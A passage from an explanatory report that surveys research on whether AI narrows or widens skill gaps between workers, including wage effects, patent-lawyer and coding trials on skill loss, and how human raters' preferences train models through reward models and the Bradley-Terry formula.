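So far the strong worker has been better at both tasks. Now suppose the strong worker has a skill of 4 at task 1 and 1 at task 2, while the weak worker has 1 and 2. Their outputs are 2 and 1.41, a difference of 0.59. If AI does task 2 at level 2, the strong worker's output rises to 2.83, but the weak worker, who already had a skill of 2 at that task, gains nothing. The difference immediately widens to 1.41, and the ratio of their outputs rises from 1.4 to 2.

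If AI does task 1 instead, the weak worker catches up with the strong one when the AI reaches level 2, then overtakes them. At a level of about 3.3, the gap is 0.59 again, but the weak worker is now ahead. Benzell and Myers point out that a study comparing only the spread of output before and after would find no change. Something like this may have happened on the shoe task at BCG, where consultants' earlier scores came to matter less but their marks remained as spread out as before.

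Which case is more common depends on whether people who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the rest. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, the college admissions test, among 1,618 Americans in a long-running survey. The correlation was weaker in some fields, such as legal services, but not negative in any industry or occupation. They suggest that this helps explain why most experiments have found that AI narrows gaps. The AI in those experiments was typically better than the worst workers but not yet better than the best, as in the second row of the table.

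SAT scores are a rough guide to skill at particular tasks, though, and the staff of a single firm are not a random sample. A firm that hires people for their overall output will employ some who are excellent at one task and poor at another, but hardly anyone who is excellent or poor at both. Benzell and Myers show that with perfect sorting, the two skills are negatively correlated inside every firm even if they are positively correlated in the population. Perfect sorting is an extreme case, in which everyone in a firm produces the same amount and AI has no gap to narrow. But sorting could still make a trial inside a selective company turn out differently from one that, like the Argentine trial, recruits the general public.

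AI can also do both tasks. With the first pair of workers, AI at level 4 on both tasks leaves a difference of 1.66, compared with 5.66 when AI is at level 16 on task 1 and cannot do task 2. At level 8 on both, the difference disappears. Balanced progress therefore closes the gap fastest. The gap can close completely only because the model has no third task that people still have to do.

### When workers misjudge the AI

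Nobody in this model can do worse with AI than without it, because everyone knows exactly when AI is better than they are. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the brand case didn't know this, and neither did the Kenyan owners who cut their prices on its advice. Benzell and Myers cite both studies as evidence against their assumption.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers, and no study has estimated it. Let a be the share of questions the AI gets right, and s the share a worker gets right alone. The worker accepts a share c of the AI's right answers and detects a share d of its wrong ones. Whenever workers reject an answer, they solve the problem themselves. The final answer can then be right in three ways:

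- The AI is right and the worker accepts its answer: a × c.
- The AI is right, but the worker rejects its answer and solves the problem alone: a × (1 − c) × s.
- The AI is wrong, and the worker notices and solves the problem alone: (1 − a) × d × s.

Final accuracy is ac + a(1 − c)s + (1 − a)ds. Suppose an expert gets 90 percent right alone, accepts 99 percent of the AI's right answers and detects 95 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose a novice gets 50 percent right alone, accepts 95 percent of the AI's right answers and detects 20 percent of its wrong ones.

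| | No AI | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Novice | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The good AI nearly closes the gap, and the bad one widens it by making the novice less accurate. With these numbers, the novice does better alone than with an AI that is right less than about 46 percent of the time. An inaccurate AI does the expert little harm, but only because the expert catches so many of its errors. An equally skilled expert who noticed just 20 percent of the bad AI's mistakes would fall from 0.90 to 0.51.

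The difference in accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how close the two have become. With the good AI it shrinks by three-quarters, but the novice goes from making five times as many mistakes as the expert to making about seven times as many, because the expert catches most of the AI's few errors and the novice passes them on. This hardly matters for product descriptions, but an employer whose customers sue over mistakes may find the expert more valuable, relative to the novice, than before.

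The brand case gives a rough idea of realistic values for d. If GPT-4's own answer was always wrong, a is zero and final accuracy is d times s. Consultants were right 84.5 percent of the time without GPT-4 and 70.6 percent with it, which implies that they detected about 84 percent of its errors. The same calculation gives about 71 percent for those who also had prompt training. Despite these high detection rates, consultants did worse with the tool, because an AI that is always wrong cannot help even a very careful user.

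The formula is too simple. It assumes that a worker is equally good at questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong, but questions that are hard for the AI are probably often hard for the worker too. When they are, detecting an error helps less. It treats d as fixed, although people may check less as the AI gets better, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to see. It also leaves out the time that checking takes.

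To decide sensibly when to rely on AI, people need to know how accurate they are on their own. People are well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so those who are 80 percent sure on average are right about 80 percent of the time. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent, as judged against a panel of five experts. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate on their own gained 0.69 percentage points more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, while those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues.

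The weaker radiologists gained more, as in most of the field studies, but knowing one's own limits seems to have helped separately. An earlier experiment by Caplin, Martin and others found the same among online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21. The result on calibration is less secure than the one on skill, because it is not statistically significant in the largest of the three groups of radiologists taken alone, or with a finer measure of calibration. Both results are correlations, so they don't show that teaching a radiologist to be better calibrated would increase the benefit from AI.

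Using AI may itself disturb calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's average confidence and stayed there. Most were already overconfident and became more so.

### Which field results fit

The support agents fit the two-task model best, since the assistant was better than the weakest agents but no better than the best. The press releases and the Argentine business email resemble the case where AI does every task well. At IG Group, AI seems to have been able to take over the planning of an article completely, but not the writing.

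In the investment and debating trials, AI did one task for everybody and left another to the worker, as in the lower rows of the first table. The two-task model could explain why stronger owners pulled ahead in the Kenyan trial, but only the checking formula allows bad advice to leave weaker owners worse off than similar owners without AI.

Either model could explain the GitHub data, in which only experienced developers clearly produced more. Neither explains why METR's maintainers took longer with AI in early 2025, because neither includes the time spent prompting, waiting and reading. The legal memo, on which the strong students did not come out ahead, is also hard to reconcile with the models. Both models assume that workers don't affect one another and always try equally hard, so they leave out the Taobao agents who started handling more chats at once and the senior programmers at Microsoft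 who may have lost time reviewing juniors' code.

Models are also easy to fit to results that are already known. None of these studies measured workers' skill at each task separately along with the AI's level, or recorded how many right and wrong suggestions each person accepted. The checking formula has three adjustable rates for every worker, so it could reproduce almost any result. Benzell and Myers recommend that experimenters measure how workers' skills are correlated and how good the AI is compared with those workers. Researchers could then predict whether the gap will narrow or widen before running a trial that gives the same people an older and a newer AI model for the same job.

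### What better models would change

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8 percent, up from 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent in November.

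A novice who hands whole projects like these to a leading model is therefore close to the case in the second table where AI is right 40 percent of the time and widens the gap. That result assumes the novice notices only a fifth of the failures. A failed project may be easier to recognize than a wrong answer, and a novice who noticed 60 percent of the failures would reach 0.57, better than without AI. The model may also be right more than 90 percent of the time on a short piece of the same project. The same novice could then catch up with the expert on one paragraph or function but fall further behind on the whole project.

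*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that the authors' own research organization, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the two-task model, differences between workers would increasingly come from the third that AI does not yet do well. If strong workers are much better at that part, their lead in output will grow as AI improves at the rest, even though AI helps everyone.

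If AI also does the remaining part, the two-task model and the formula both predict that the gap will almost disappear. But an employer may then have little reason to pay for either worker.

### From output to pay

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger and coauthor Seyed Hosseini accept the experimental results but object to treating them as forecasts about inequality. The experiments give everyone the same task, while in real firms juniors and seniors do different work. At a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, and a partner manages clients and sets strategy. If both had to write a memo with AI, the associate would probably gain more. But a firm whose AI drafts good memos may hire fewer associates, and a trial that gives workers a tool cannot measure that effect on hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) found that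 junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with other firms. *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* also warns, as GovAI does, that inequality between occupations could rise while it falls within each one.

Even people who keep their jobs and produce more may not earn more, because pay also depends on how many others can do the work, as Noy and Zhang pointed out. *Expertise*, by Autor and Thompson, compares how computers changed the work of American accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that required training. Inventory clerks lost some of their most skilled work, such as checking prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

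| | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the contrast by assuming that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. When machines take over the expert tasks, less-trained people can enter, which raises employment and lowers pay. Automating the simple tasks instead leaves fewer people qualified for the remaining work, and those who are qualified earn more. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring expertise by how rare and specialized the words in task descriptions are. They acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that more productive clerks may have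 met all the demand for their work.

A narrower performance gap can therefore be good or bad for a beginner's pay. If AI lets untrained people do what used to be the hard part of a job, they can enter the occupation, but pay in it will tend to fall. If AI lets them do only the easy part, they will look more productive in an experiment on that part but still be unable to get the job. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) also rejects the common assumption that workers exposed to automation must lose pay.

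The overall effect on inequality depends on how such changes add up, and economists using similar ideas have made opposite forecasts. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, expect AI to reduce wage inequality. They estimated a model of the American labor market in which people choose occupations, learn on the job and switch occupations when they would benefit. In the model, AI can do a task instead of a person, make everyone faster at it, or simplify it so it requires less skill. They asked language models to rate which tasks AI will affect and how, then checked the ratings against experts' assessments and experimental results.

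They measure inequality by the 90-10 ratio, the wage of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers divided by the wage of someone who earns more than only 10 percent. With moderate AI progress, the ratio falls by 24 percent in the long run, and average wages rise by 28 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress. Simplification causes the decline, because it lets less skilled people do better in their own occupations and compete for jobs that were out of their reach. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

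These figures assume that everyone adopts AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, the ratio falls by only 15 percent and average wages rise by 0.3 percent. In *Study*, a summary from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Althoff calls the research "the more optimistic case" for AI's effect on inequality.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, also find that AI opens up skilled occupations, but in their main model inequality between occupations still rises. By their estimates, the most expert occupations gain the most productivity. These occupations also face little new competition, since few people are close to qualifying as, say, a surgeon, even if AI makes the job somewhat easier. In a second version, where AI makes retraining easier but does not raise productivity,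 inequality between occupations falls by about 9 percent, and most of that decline takes nine years.

The two forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. Hosseini and Lichtinger study only gaps between occupations, while Althoff and Reichardt include pay differences within them, where simplification also has a large effect. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, higher productivity in an occupation also does little to raise its relative pay, because the extra output lowers the price of what the occupation produces. Both teams use language models to predict how much easier AI will make each task, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say that such predictions are hard to check.

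Althoff and Reichardt included simplification in their model because of the experiments in which weaker workers gained most. In their model, faster AI progress reduces inequality further. In Benzell and Myers's model, those early results can reverse once AI is better than everyone at one task and people differ mainly in the others. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether AI will simplify those other tasks too. If it makes checking a contract as easy as drafting one, Althoff and Reichardt's forecast is more plausible. If checking stays hard, the people who can do it will be scarce and probably well paid.

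In Althoff and Reichardt's model, simplification also reduces learning, because people learn by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them. Average skill falls as a result, most of all in verbal and technical work. On balance, simplification lowers average wages by about 3 percent.

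## What people can do once the AI is taken away

Althoff and Reichardt's model assumes that people learn less when AI makes their tasks easier. Researchers can check this only by testing people without AI, because work produced with AI does not show what the person has learned. For example, the good grades that Noy and Zhang's writers received mostly reflected ChatGPT's ability. Scores that rise over several months of AI use are also weak evidence of learning, since the developer may have updated the model or the person may have become better at prompting it.

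A useful test of unaided skill uses a new problem, because people can repeat an answer the AI just gave them. It also needs a comparison group that practiced without AI for the same length of time, since most people improve with any practice. Ideally the test comes weeks later, in a setting where people can't secretly use a chatbot. It should also cover the skill the job still requires, which for someone who gets drafts from AI is mainly seeing what is wrong with those drafts. Few studies do all of this. In the Argentine trial, for example, participants answered questions about the same case immediately after the task.

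### Three months of patent drafting

A trial with American patent lawyers comes closest to testing what people can do once AI assistance is removed. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave some of the lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, then tested everyone without it. A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. Patent lawyers call words such as "must" and "essential" patent profanity because even one can needlessly narrow a claim, which can be a large loss for the owner. Juniors spend years under supervision learning to avoid such mistakes.

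The researchers approached 24 law firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 took part, according to Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Of the 156 lawyers the firms put forward, 133 completed the introduction to the study. The researchers then randomly chose 90 of them to get access to InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google Labs, while the other 43 kept using their usual legal software. InFlow could rewrite a selected passage, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or expert would, and search a document for inconsistencies. The 90 lawyers used it in their daily work as well as in the tests.

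In the two drafting tests, lawyers wrote part of an application from an inventor's notes and drawings for a fictional invention. In the review test, they received a fictional, AI-generated application full of errors of substance and style. They had to correct it without AI and list its strengths and weaknesses.

| Test | Took it, without AI access | Took it, with AI access | AI during the test | Effect of AI access |
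|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, after about 10 days | 35 | 70 | Yes, for those with access | +0.34 SD |
| Draft, after about 90 days | 31 | 67 | Yes, for those with access | +0.38 SD |
| Review, after about 90 days | 29 | 62 | No | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

Two attorneys, drawn at random from six at another firm, graded each piece without knowing who had used AI. They scored it on whether it would hold up in court, described the invention accurately, made suitably broad claims, and was complete and clear. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59, so even experts disagree a good deal about what makes a good patent.

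An effect of 0.34 SD is equivalent to moving up about ten percentile places in the comparison group. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) gained more on the drafts than seniors did, much as in the early studies of support agents and writers. On the review, however, seniors who had worked with AI did better than seniors who had not, while juniors who had worked with AI did no better on average than other juniors. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes the juniors' scores as splitting, with more strong ones and more weak ones. Autor told Fortune that AI seems to be "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*).

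The groups are too small to support that contrast. Only 24 of the 91 lawyers who did the review were juniors, and only seven of those had worked without AI. A rough calculation, ignoring any adjustments the researchers made, puts the margin of error at about 0.9 SD for juniors and 0.5 SD for seniors. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost as much. The margin for the difference between juniors and seniors is about one SD, so the trial is weak evidence that AI improves seniors' skill more. The wider spread is equally uncertain, because seven scores give little idea of how much juniors would normally differ.

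About a third of the lawyers never did the review (33 percent of those without AI and 31 percent of those with it). The similar shares are reassuring, but the lawyers who dropped out may still have differed between the groups. The trial was also smaller than planned. Its registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, allowed for up to 350 participants, who were to review existing drafts at the start and again three months later. They did a review only at the end, so the researchers could not measure how much each lawyer's reviewing had improved.

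Even if the seniors' gain is real, it could have several causes. Correcting an AI's draft is much like correcting a junior's, so seniors with the tool may have practiced reviewing more than their colleagues. They had also spent three months reading AI-written patent text, and the application they had to correct was AI-written, so some of what they learned may have been a model's typical faults rather than patent law. The second draft and the review also shared a four-hour limit, so anyone who finished the draft sooner with AI had more time for the review.

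Google conducted and funded the study and supplied the tool. All of Autor's co-authors worked at Google, where he was a visiting fellow. Google was also a client of the law firms, which gave them some reason to cooperate. Google told Fortune that it regarded the paper as Autor's independent research, but Lichtenberg also reports that MIT's human-subjects committee had determined that MIT was not engaged in the research. None of this suggests that the blind grading was unfair, and a company promoting its tool would be unlikely to invent the result for juniors. But a larger trial by people with no stake in the tool would be very useful, preferably over a longer period. As Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, three months cannot show what happens over a career.

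### New skills at work and at school

Unlike the patent lawyers, who already knew their profession, the people Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* were learning something new. The 52 software engineers all used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to use Trio to write a timer that runs alongside other functions, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half could use an AI assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, saw their code and could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

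The engineers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 SD. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the comparison group's score, although Shen and Tamkin describe it as a 17 percent reduction. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

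The largest difference was in debugging. Engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Losing debugging skill is worrying because people who supervise coding agents will mostly be looking for errors in code they didn't write.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works and which supported Shen through a fellowship, describes them as mostly junior. The result is therefore about people new to a tool rather than new to programming. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which encourages people to let the AI do the job. They gave the quiz right afterward, and an engineer who uses Trio every day for a month might catch up.

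In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants, most of whom had never coded, problems that the firm would normally hand to a data scientist. Each consultant got two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could not solve them on its own. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 after a short training session. The other group was trained to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and other public resources.

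Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction, on a scale set by the work of BCG's own data scientists. The ChatGPT users who already had some coding skill matched the data scientists in coding and statistics. But when everyone later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that those who had used it did any better. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes the wearer stronger only while it is on.

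The consultants may still have learned something from ChatGPT, since the trial found only that they learned no more than a comparison group that spent the same hours on the same kinds of problem using public resources. The trial may also understate what they learned. Of the 986 consultants who took part, only 487 submitted any work. If ChatGPT kept weaker consultants going who would otherwise have given up, their scores would have lowered the ChatGPT group's average on the final questions.

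The consultants with ChatGPT also became overconfident about it. After the experiment, they were worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve. Their hours of practice may have taught them little about its limits because it had mostly helped with the problems they were given.

School students, like the engineers, have shown an actual loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Those who could ask GPT-4 did 48 percent better on math practice problems, but on a later exam without it, they did 17 percent worse than students who had practiced without AI. The trial also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. It raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practiced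 without AI.

### Trials in which AI users learned more

In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues asked people to practice writing cover letters, some with an AI writing tool and some without. On a later test without the tool, those who had practiced with it wrote better letters than those who had practiced without it, although they had spent less time practicing and typed less. Other people, asked to predict the result, had expected the AI group to learn less. In a further experiment, people who only read an AI-written example, without practicing, did about as well as those who had practiced with the tool.

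So the letter-writers learned from the example. A good cover letter shows nearly everything a learner needs to imitate, such as the order of points and the tone, and people can copy these without understanding much more. Correct code shows how a program should look but not what happens when it goes wrong, which the debugging questions tested. The letter-writers were also tested on the same kind of letter they had practiced. The result would be more impressive if it carried over to other writing, such as a complaint or a grant application.

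Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes found that students could also learn more with an ordinary chatbot not adapted for teaching. Students with access to it worked just as long but spent 10 percent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. They also rated the work as 13 percent more enjoyable. That could matter more over a whole degree than in a single session, since students who enjoy a subject tend to keep studying it.

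However, the students who seemed to have learned more were also more likely to break the rule against using AI on the test, so their scores may partly reflect the AI's help rather than their own skill. Excluding the cheaters would not fully solve this problem, since they may be weaker students than the rest, but a supervised test in a room without internet access would.

In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview, Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomized trial in which law students had to draw legal rules out of a set of materials, apply them and revise their analysis. Students who used AI in the early part did better later, even after losing access to it, which surprised the researchers. AI may have helped them understand the materials more clearly. If so, they learned the law relevant to one problem, which is useful but not the same as becoming better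 at legal reasoning. Schwarcz also discusses the risks of using AI for revision, when it could make a student's existing analysis worse.

AI can also guide people's practice without doing the task for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a trial in which 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured, a larger effect on learning than almost any other in these trials.

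These positive results also include the German IT apprentices, the support agents who stayed faster during AI outages, and the European call-center agents whose trainers used AI to analyze their calls.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

Most of these people were learning a skill. A study of Polish doctors tested whether people can lose a skill they have had for years. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

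Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four centers that introduced AI for detecting polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were highly experienced.

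The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to a marker on the screen search less attentively when it isn't there. If so, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than the ability to recognize an adenoma, and might recover that habit after a few weeks without AI. Either way, patients examined without AI would be worse off.

But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of 734 examinations, a lower rate than before they had the tool, though randomized trials have usually found that such tools raise detection. The patients in the second period may therefore have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Either could explain part of the fall in detection. The study does not establish that three months of AI use makes experienced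 doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run a trial in which some doctors get the tool, others don't, and everyone regularly does examinations without it.

### What the learners did differently

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their engineers and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
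| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the upper three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the lower three about 69 percent, almost the same as the engineers without AI. Those who repeatedly had the AI fix their errors scored lowest and took the longest. They asked it plenty of questions, so the amount of contact with the AI doesn't explain the difference. The better scorers asked it for explanations rather than fixes.

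The engineers chose how to use the assistant, though. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the trial shows that access to AI lowered the average score, but it doesn't show that the style of use caused the differences between groups. People who ask about concepts may be better programmers, or may care more about passing the quiz. The exact scores also mean little because each group had only two to seven people, and the 86 percent comes from a group of two.

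Other evidence suggests that the way people use AI does matter. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, the researchers decided which students got hints and which could get full answers, so differences in ability cannot explain why only the second group fell behind. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* warns that such experiments control which interface people get but not how they think, and students can still ignore a hint or guess their way through.

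As far as anyone can tell, the people who learn are those who do some of the thinking the AI could have done for them. Some ask about the idea behind the code and then write it themselves, and others let the AI write it and then work out why it is right. People who just accept the AI's answer learn little, whether it writes all the code at once or fixes one error at a time. The cover letters are an exception, since people learned from reading a good example alone. Reading examples probably works for skills people can pick up by imitation, but not for finding faults, which is the skill AI users need most.

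Many people seem to stop using their own judgment when an answer is already on the screen. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer when they were unsure. When AI advice appeared automatically, the share of questions they declined fell from 35 percent to 1 percent, even though the researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, so they were able to judge for themselves, but even then they were far less careful than people without AI.

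### How a small lead can grow

If checking an AI's work builds skill and accepting it unchecked erodes skill, small differences between people can grow large. A simple model shows how this could happen. Its numbers are invented, so only the general pattern matters.

Let s be a person's unaided skill on a scale from 0 to 100, and v the share of AI outputs that the person checks thoroughly. Suppose skill rises each month by a tenth of its distance from 100 if the person checks everything, and falls by a tenth of its current level if they check nothing. Weighting these two rates by v gives a monthly change of 0.1 × v × (100 − s) − 0.1 × (1 − v) × s, which simplifies to 0.1 × (100v − s). Skill therefore drifts toward 100v. Wherever they began, someone who checks 80 percent of the outputs ends up near 80, and someone who checks 20 percent ends up near 20.

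How much people check probably depends on how much they know, because a novice finds checking slow and seldom catches anything. Suppose that people with a skill below 50 check 20 percent of outputs and everyone else checks 80 percent. Two colleagues who begin on either side of that line will then move apart:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker colleague | 45 | 27 | 22 |
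| Stronger colleague | 55 | 73 | 78 |
| Difference | 10 | 46 | 56 |

With a good AI, their work could look much the same throughout, so their manager might not notice until the AI made a serious mistake.

Whether people split into two lasting groups depends on how steeply checking rises with skill. If checking rises steadily from 25 percent of outputs among people with no skill to 75 percent among people with full skill, everyone's skill drifts toward 50 out of 100 and the gap closes. Two lasting groups can form only if, somewhere on the scale, ten extra points of skill go with more than ten extra percentage points of checking. Nobody has measured this in a workplace. The junior patent lawyers' scores, with more at both the high and low ends, fit the start of a split, but there were so few juniors that the pattern could also be chance.

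One remedy in the model is to require the weaker colleague to check 80 percent of outputs, which would bring both people to the same level. This result depends on the assumption that checking teaches a novice as much as an expert. A junior who doesn't know what could be wrong with a patent claim may learn nothing from checking it, however long they spend. In that case, novices need to learn the basics some other way before checking helps them.

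*The Capability Transfer* models two cohorts of workers under the stricter assumption that expertise forms only through unassisted practice on work the AI cannot do. When the AI's advice is usually right, accepting it is sensible in each case, but each acceptance removes some of the practice that would have made the person an expert. Paying workers for accuracy would not fix this and could make it worse, because the surest way for a novice to be accurate is to accept good advice.

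Better models make the problem harder, since they leave less work that a beginner can do and the AI cannot. A firm that wants experts in ten years then has to pay beginners for practice it does not need today, and may lose them to a competitor once they are trained. IBM seems willing to take that risk. It announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to have people to promote into senior roles later. But it also moved those jobs away from coding and toward work with customers, so new recruits will get less practice at finding faults in code than earlier ones did.

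## How human judgments enter AI systems, and who has supplied them since 2017

AI developers pay raters to compare or score a model's outputs during training, and the raters' choices affect how the model later behaves for everyone. A junior programmer who checks AI-written code, by contrast, is judging the output of a finished model.

### How a choice between two answers trains a model

OpenAI used about 40 raters to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

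1. Raters wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 of these examples.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two outputs raters would prefer by giving each a score.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely.

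No person judges anything in the third step, so a fairly small number of human choices can steer a very large model.

The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The odds that A wins are P / (1 − P), and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log odds, equals the difference between the scores: ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give A an even chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

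The formula has no term for who the raters are. Consider an invented question with one correct and one wrong answer. Sixty percent of the raters are strong and choose the correct answer with probability 0.9. The other 40 percent choose it with probability only 0.3. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.66 / 0.34), which by coincidence is also 0.66. The table adds two cases in which raters get help from AI:

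| Illustration | Strong raters | Weak raters | Pooled rate | Score lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AI helps the weak raters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| A shared assistant misleads everyone | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | −0.94 |

In the last case, the reward model learns the wrong answer, and the AI then learns to give it. Hiring more raters would not help if they all used the same assistant, because their choices would only reinforce the wrong score. Without an assistant, the correct answer stays ahead as long as more than a third of the raters are strong. Using only the strong raters would work better than helping the weak ones, giving the correct answer a lead of 2.20, but the developer would have to know which raters were strong.

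Training also exaggerates majority preferences. The InstructGPT researchers penalized the model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior, but they gave the penalty a weight of only 0.02. In the simplest version of their method, if training ran to its mathematical optimum, a score lead of 0.66 would multiply the odds of the better-scoring answer by e^(0.66 / 0.02), or about 200 trillion. Real training stops far short of that, but an answer that two-thirds of raters prefer can still become the one the AI gives nearly every time.

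*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, calls the formula a useful approximation. The formula assumes that each answer has a single underlying strength and that raters' choices reflect it with some noise. That assumption makes sense if the minority of raters made a mistake, but less so if they want something different.

### From three-second choices to forty screened raters

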